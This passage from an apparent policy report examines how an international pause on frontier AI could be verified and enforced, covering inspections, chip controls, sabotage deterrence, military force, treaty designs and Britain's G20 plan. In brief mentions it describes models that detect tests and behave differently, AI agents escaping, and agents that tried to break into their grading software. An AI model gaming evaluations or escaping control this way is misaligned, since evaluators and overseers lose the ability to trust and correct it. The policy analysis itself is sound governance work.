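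Evaluators can also test a company's models at intervals and ask for an explanation if one improves unexpectedly. Such an improvement would only be a reason to investigate, because researchers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it. Some models can detect tests and may behave differently during them.

Making some research illegal would discourage most people even if inspectors missed many violations. Scher expects that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative. If a forbidden training run would shrink to an undetectable size in 2.1 years at the normal pace of research, and progress is proportional to effort, the same reduction would take 21 years with 10% of the effort. Automated research could make this calculation useless, because legal penalties would not deter AI models.

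### The cost to privacy and scientific freedom

These restrictions would affect many people who did not intend to cheat. Researchers might have to register experiments in advance, install monitoring software on their work computers and submit papers to a censor before publication. In the strictest version, they would work in secure rooms without their own phones. Inspectors might search a suspect's files or use a lie detector, although scientists have not shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening employees. Software that looked for forbidden research in requests to AI models would also have to process ordinary customers' private questions.

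Forbidden research would be hard to define. A student trying to train a medical-imaging model with fewer scans might discover something useful for every kind of AI, and neither she nor a reviewer could easily predict that when she registered the project. Computer scientists often publish code as they work, and they would have to stop doing so in restricted fields.

Governments have restricted scientific ideas before. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. AI training methods would be at least as hard to contain, because many more people can use them.

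Scher warns that bad actors could use these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger is greatest where courts and journalists cannot challenge the authorities. A Chinese security agency could use software installed to enforce a treaty to watch academics for unrelated reasons, and foreign inspectors might help it without realising. An international judge who approved searches, with the host country's consent, could prevent some abuse. Automated reviews that show people only suspected violations would also help, provided the software did not flag too much legitimate research.

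A pause of a year or two might not justify all this. The case for restricting research is much stronger if the pause is meant to last decades, but then two generations of researchers would work under the restrictions.

### Would inspections give away secrets?

Companies and armed forces have good reason to fear that inspectors would learn their secrets, and both Washington and Beijing would be right to reject an arrangement that gave a rival free access to their computers. Cryptography partly addresses this problem by allowing verification without exposing those secrets. An article on Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, while showing only the result. An American company could prove that a sampled request used an approved model without handing over either the request or the model. But such proofs are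 not yet practical enough for a system as large as a frontier model, so the working draft relies on sealed rooms and reruns until the proofs improve.

Sealed rooms create their own risks. To rerun a request, the room needs a copy of the model, so the owner has to put one of its most valuable secrets next to equipment that a foreign government built. Even a correct result can reveal information. The inspectors could also program their computer to return a different result from the owner's on purpose, using each mismatch to send out one bit of information, a yes or a no. The two sides would need to agree on how many mismatches to tolerate before investigating.

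The hardest case is a suspicious result with no obvious cause. The inspectors will want to see more of the data, but even an innocent owner may be unwilling to show it. A false alarm at a military site could then lead to a dispute like Iraq's with the weapons inspectors, in which secrecy looked like guilt. The draft proposes agreeing in advance on steps that reveal progressively more until both sides can tell an error from cheating. It does not say what those steps should be, or what happens if a government refuses to take the last one.

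A government can protect its secrets much more easily if its data centres are shut down, because inspectors need to know very little about a data centre to confirm that it is using almost no electricity. In the review *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centres could reopen once better verification tools were available. Until then, customers would lose services that the treaty was not meant to forbid, and each month without them would add to the pressure on both governments to leave.

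## What could be done to violators and states that stay out

Suppose a year into a pause, American satellites find an undeclared data centre in China that seems to be training a large model, and Beijing refuses to let inspectors in. Somebody has to decide whether this is a violation and what to do before the training run ends. No higher authority can force the Chinese government to comply, and China has nuclear weapons. Other governments can only make the project less rewarding or try to stop it. They would have the same problem if the data centre were in the United States.

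Punishing a violator afterwards is unlikely to be enough. If inspectors have a one-in-three chance of catching and stopping a secret project, a government gains on average by cheating unless the penalty hurts at least twice as much as success would help. A government that expects success to bring military dominance will not fear tariffs much. The most useful responses therefore take away what the violator would gain.

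### Who decides, and how fast

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a procedure for handling suspected violations in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI calls the draft illustrative and its numbers guesses. A government notifies the state it suspects, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, an Executive Council of 15 states can order an inspection by majority vote, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats on this council, but none has a veto.

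Even if the council votes at once, up to a week may pass between the complaint and the inspection. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would complete almost a quarter of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A site with 9,000 would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP before the accused government had to explain itself. The procedure might interrupt a very large project, but it would discover a small one only after it had finished. The accused must also approve the inspectors. MIRI wants the new agency to keep lists of acceptable inspectors, but a government that wanted to delay could still object to the names.

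The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed so that a Security Council veto could not block the return of sanctions. The Council lifted its sanctions, but if any other party complained that Iran was violating the agreement, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, although China and Russia called the move invalid. An AI agreement could similarly make benefits such as chip deliveries expire every month unless the other parties renewed them, so that punishing a violator would not require winning a vote.

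An agreement between only the United States and China might have no council. Each government would judge the evidence for itself, which is faster but makes wishful thinking more likely. Officials who had staked their careers on the agreement would be inclined to accept an innocent explanation, and those who wanted to race would be inclined to reject one. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand that certain acts, such as refusing inspectors for more than a day, count as violations whatever the reason.

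### Disclosure and a restart

The mildest response is to publish the evidence. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had admitted the plant's existence to the International Atomic Energy Agency a few days earlier, apparently because it knew Western governments had found it. Inspectors visited the next month, and the disclosure probably helped win Chinese and Russian votes for new sanctions in 2010. But Iran kept the plant and later enriched uranium there.

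Disclosing a violation deters the violator mainly by making other penalties easier to organise. It also carries risks for the accuser, because a rival may learn from the published evidence how to hide its next site or who the informant was. If the accuser withholds its best evidence, as the United States did over Russia's 9M729 missile, its case is less convincing.

The other parties can also resume their own development, which is the threat that deters cheating in Gan's model. They can do this without anyone's permission and without acting on Chinese territory. However, doing so restarts a race that endangers the whole world, including countries with no AI companies.

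A restart takes preparation. To win military support for the 1963 test ban, the Kennedy administration promised to keep the laboratories and equipment needed to resume atmospheric tests quickly. Governments in an AI pause could similarly keep research teams together and data centres in working order. That would make their threat to restart more believable, but a nervous rival might think they were getting ready to leave the pause.

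A limited restart would be less dangerous than a full race. The United States could announce that it would train a model no stronger than the one China appeared to have, and that it would stop if China readmitted the inspectors. But it would have to guess how strong the Chinese model was, and each side would be tempted to overestimate the other's.

### Withholding chips and other benefits

Under MIRI's draft, the council could call for sanctions against a violator or require it to surrender AI hardware. A country that imports its chips would suffer badly if the supply stopped, and the United States would suffer much less.

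Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. In April 2025 Washington restricted sales of a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for inventory it could no longer sell. The target can also retaliate. That same month China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted those restrictions in July as part of a deal to restore the supply of rare earths. A government that needs its rival's exports may not be able to keep a penalty in place for long.

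Denying a country chips becomes less effective as it learns to make its own. Suppose a country wants a million new H100-equivalents a year. An embargo would cut its new supply by 90% if its own factories can make 100,000, but by only 20% if they can make 800,000. An embargo also gives the country a strong reason to build more factories, so it gradually weakens its own effect. China is not yet that self-sufficient, and Huawei's dependence on foreign memory leaves other countries with considerable leverage. That leverage will last longest for memory and chipmaking machines.

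An embargo also does nothing about chips that a country already has. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for twenty sites with 100,000 each. Cutting off new deliveries would slow the growth of China's computing power over the following year, but it would not stop a training run already under way.

Chip denial can reward compliance only if the restrictions end when the target complies. If Washington withholds chips from China whether or not China keeps an agreement to pause, the controls give Beijing no reason to keep it. This is a practical problem with permanent export controls, separate from Beijing's complaint that they are unfair. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows the danger of withdrawing a reward for compliance. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits when President Trump left the agreement in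 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year.

Delivered chips are hard to take back, and they make later cheating faster. Suppliers could limit the danger by sending chips in small instalments, or by letting China use them in monitored data centres abroad. MIRI's draft would normally allow tracked sales of chips between parties, but sales of the machines that make chips would depend on how likely the buyer seemed to divert them or leave the treaty. China could therefore gain chips by joining while still depending on foreign suppliers. That dependence would preserve the penalty but might make Beijing unwilling to sign.

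### Controls that can switch chips off

A government could act much faster if it could stop a violator's chips remotely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of enforcement to an employer withholding tax from wages, which leaves the authorities with less to collect later. Its proposed "Compute Pause Button" would combine limits built into chips with tracking and export rules. The paper acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready.

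Offline licensing could provide the jointly held keys that Finke hopes for. A chip would run only while it held an unexpired licence, a short piece of code that both governments had signed. With a 30-day licence, a violator that had just renewed could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 H100s before the chips stopped, but a seven-day licence would end the run with most of the work undone.

Other limits could be permanent, so no official would have to activate them in a crisis. Engineers could allow a chip to exchange data quickly only with a small, fixed group of others. The group could run a model that answers customers' questions, but it could not be combined with thousands more chips to train a frontier model.

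These controls would not work on chips that lack them, including most chips in use today and any that China made secretly. A state might also extract the keys or find a flaw in the design. Working controls would be dangerous too, because a government could threaten to shut down all the chips over Taiwan or tariffs, and a hospital's software might run on the same chips as a forbidden project. Putin's worry about foreigners who could press a button is reasonable, whatever his other motives. Separate licences for training and for serving customers would reduce the harm, provided the chip could reliably distinguish the two.

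### Making data centres easy to destroy

The AI Futures Project's Plan A reaches a similar result by harsher means. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI. In the project's *AI 2040*, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The penalty for breaking the deal is "mutually assured compute destruction". According to the critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, either country can destroy the other's computing power but must expect to lose its own in return.

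The plan would place Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, next to the rival power in each case. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land, though both have their own interests. He also doubts that making data centres vulnerable would make the two powers safer.

The threat to destroy each other's data centres would be weaker if one side had hidden chips. Suppose each country has ten million H100-equivalents in declared data centres, and China also has 200,000 in a secret one. Before any attacks, the secret site gives China 2% more computing power. After the two countries destroy each other's declared data centres, China has the only large cluster left. The threat would therefore deter cheating only if inspectors had already done a good job of finding chips.

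### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers think rivals can deter each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang called their version "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They expected that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than accept the rival's dominance. It might start by recruiting an insider to corrupt a training run, then hack the power supply, and bomb the data centre if nothing else worked. A government that understood this would see little point in trying for dominance. *5 Plan A scenarios* counts it as an advantage that MAIM would not need a treaty, just as nuclear deterrence was established without one.

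Critics doubted that a government would know when to attack. An invasion begins when troops cross a border, but a laboratory can hand its research over to AI gradually, so no single step would seem to justify a bombing. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not require perfectly clear limits, and that governments could clarify them by talking. Those talks would be very important because, although uncertainty would probably make a cautious government stop early, a more confident one might go too far by mistake.

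A state also cannot sabotage a project it has not found. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that frontier projects involve too many people and too much equipment to hide from a major intelligence service. This is persuasive for a site with a million H100-equivalents but much less so for one with 10,000. If algorithms keep improving, projects will need fewer chips and be harder to find, which will make both sabotage and satellite searches less reliable.

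The most worrying objection is that sabotage could start a war. An American general whose base lost power might not believe that China had meant to hit only the data centre next door. The proposal recommends building data centres far from cities and explaining in advance which actions would lead to which responses. It also describes a race without deterrence as more dangerous. That comparison depends on how likely the race is to end in catastrophe, which neither the proposal's supporters nor its critics can measure.

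A threat of sabotage is also difficult to demonstrate. If Chinese hackers know of a flaw that would let them disable an American data centre, they cannot reveal it without helping the Americans repair it. If they use it quietly, the engineers may blame faulty equipment and start again. The Stuxnet program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. Sabotage may delay a project, but a state that relies on it has to keep finding new flaws to exploit.

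*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes adding to the scheme an international organisation that would move most frontier computing into a few secure facilities and coordinate development there. Concentrating the chips would make them easier to watch and, if the organisation broke down, easier to attack or seize.

### Military force

MIRI would write the use of force into the treaty. If a party has credible evidence that any state is violating the core limits in order to build superintelligence, it may take "protective actions", from hacking to military strikes on data centres. It should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it may not seize territory or overthrow a government. Aaron Scher of MIRI likewise included the destruction of infrastructure among possible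 penalties in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

The attacker does not need the council's permission, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. That allows a quick response, but it also lets one government start a war over a mistake. Under the draft, the parties promise not to retaliate, but a country is least likely to keep that promise while it is being bombed. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. A state that had not joined would not have agreed to any of these terms.

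Attacks on nuclear facilities have had mixed results. In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, and the Security Council condemned it unanimously. Iraq responded by starting a larger secret weapons programme, much of which foreign governments discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly destroy the building but leave other governments unable to monitor the rest of the country's AI development. It would also come too late if the developer had already copied the model's weights to another site.

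Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but President Johnson decided against it in September 1964, a month before China's first test. Soviet officials sounded out Washington about a similar attack in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, but did not attack. Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres in October 2026 show that nuclear weapons do not always deter such attacks. But Ukraine and Russia had been at war for years, and Ukraine had comparatively little to lose. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre in peacetime, it would risk a nuclear war to prevent a danger that China might not believe in.

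### Four designs for an agreement

The designs below differ most in what happens after a violation. In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty that would require developers above a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, starts with national bans and licences and then adds international institutions.

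| Design | Parties | Limit | Inspector | Penalty | Exit or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Any state that joins | 10²⁴ FLOP for training; 10²³ for later training of an existing model | A new International Superintelligence Agency | Extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions; sabotage or force as a last resort | No end date; 12 months' notice, during which the state gives up or disables its large chip clusters |
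| Conditional AI safety treaty | States, through their AI safety institutes | Strict oversight above a compute threshold | The network of institutes | An order to pause development | A pause depends on whether the risks are acceptable |
| *A Narrow Path* | National governments first, then a treaty | No superintelligence and no AI that improves other AI; licences tied to compute | An International AI Safety Commission | Loss of licences; cases before an international tribunal | Aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years |
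| Plan A | The United States and China, then other states | No runaway self-improvement | The two governments, which can see how each other's chips are used | Destruction of compute, with retaliation in kind | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 |

The conditional treaty would be the easiest of these for governments to accept, because it would stop only the projects that auditors consider too dangerous. But the decision to pause would depend on tests that, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, cannot certify a model as safe. An order from a network of institutes or a tribunal would work much better on a company than on a government running its own secret project.

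MIRI's penalties are severe enough to frighten a government, which also gives governments a reason not to sign. A state that left would have to give up its large chip clusters and could still face an attack afterwards. Plan A gives the parties more to lose by violating it. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the plan's slowdown would still bring extraordinary economic growth. However, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. Without an agreed way to settle a disputed inspection, two governments that could destroy each other's data centres would be in a very dangerous position.

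### Bringing in states that stay out

Most countries will never train a frontier model, but an agreement would need the cooperation of many of them. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control parts of the chip supply, and other countries could host projects that move abroad. Friedman expects these governments to bargain over technology, exemptions and security guarantees. He thinks the AI Futures Project was wrong to call worldwide participation "surprisingly easy".

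Taiwan is the most awkward case because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China would object to its signing a treaty as a state. Under MIRI's draft, a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, so a dispute over Taiwan's status could stop most of the world's production. The World Trade Organization avoided the question of statehood by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", weeks after China joined. An AI agreement could use a similar formula, though China might demand something in return.

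Chips are the best inducement the parties can offer. MIRI's draft would normally deny non-parties both chips and the machines for making them. A country that wanted AI for its hospitals and banks could join, give up training runs it could not have afforded anyway, and keep its supply of chips. This would work less well on Russia, which already gets chips from smugglers.

Access to models is a weaker incentive, because anyone can already download good ones and a pause would prevent the parties from making much better ones. Some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would create a joint international laboratory with the sole right to train models above a certain size. Its members could share whatever it produced, but it would also be an exceptionally valuable target for spies.

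The parties should share safety technology with everyone. If a non-party's AI agents escape, they can attack computers in any country, so withholding the means to control them would be a foolish penalty. Sharing might also help build relationships that later bring a country into the agreement.

Exceptions can undermine all these incentives. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it has tested nuclear weapons. Yet in 2008, at American urging, the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology, which they had largely reserved for treaty members. They had strategic reasons, but the decision showed other governments that an important country could stay out and still get the benefits. The United States and China would face similar pressure to make exceptions for friendly states, starting with Russia in China's case.

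### Brakes that do not require trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who formerly led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two governments only need to agree on which outcomes would be catastrophic for both, and do not have to start by limiting training. They would then choose early warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the amount of AI research AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. If the signs showed that danger was growing faster than the safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow down or stop.

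Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and to carry consequences serious enough that complying makes sense. Her plan is politically easier than a permanent ceiling because a government that doubts the danger can sign it believing it will never have to slow down. But most of the warning signs would appear inside a company or a secret laboratory, and the country that saw them first would be the one that had to slow down. One such sign appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's agents tried to break into their grading software, but OpenAI's competitors had no duty to slow down.

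Disputes over the signs would be easier to settle if the tests were convincing. Scholefield and colleagues describe a suggestion by the researcher Righetti to design tests by working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers. One example is a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make biological weapons. Such trials take time, so the parties would have to run them regularly instead of waiting for an alarm.

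Wagman also chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The task force has no treaty and cannot fine a country. Its members assess one another and publish lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks then become more careful about dealing with those countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. AI regulators could publish similar lists, and chip suppliers and cloud companies could treat listed countries as risky customers.

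The method works best on countries that need foreign money and have few powerful allies. In 2023 the task force suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine but did not put Russia on either of its lists, although Ukraine had asked it to. China and the United States would be at least as hard to list.

### The British plan for the G20

The task force began at a G7 summit in 1989. The British government hopes to start something comparable for AI at the G20, whose members include the United States, China and Russia. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and presented the country as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Greek news site Enikos, summarizing Politico's analysis, reported that his model is Gordon Brown, who brought the G20 together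 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

Burnham gave more detail on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact" and lists four principles. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check their work. AI should also serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit in December, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

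He was responding partly to a letter from the institute warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also told a parliamentary committee that public and private organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Amodei has welcomed the effort, saying no company or country can do this work alone, 杨 reported.

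The four principles set no limit on training and no penalty. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead but needs the support of both the United States and China.

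Burnham has a better chance of getting technical standards if he starts with them, as he intends. If the members agreed on what counts as a serious AI incident and how quickly to report it, they could later make chip sales depend on reporting. Trump could accept the standards without accepting a new international body, and Beijing has already called for a framework with broad support. Persuading either government to agree to a penalty that might one day apply to itself would be much harder.
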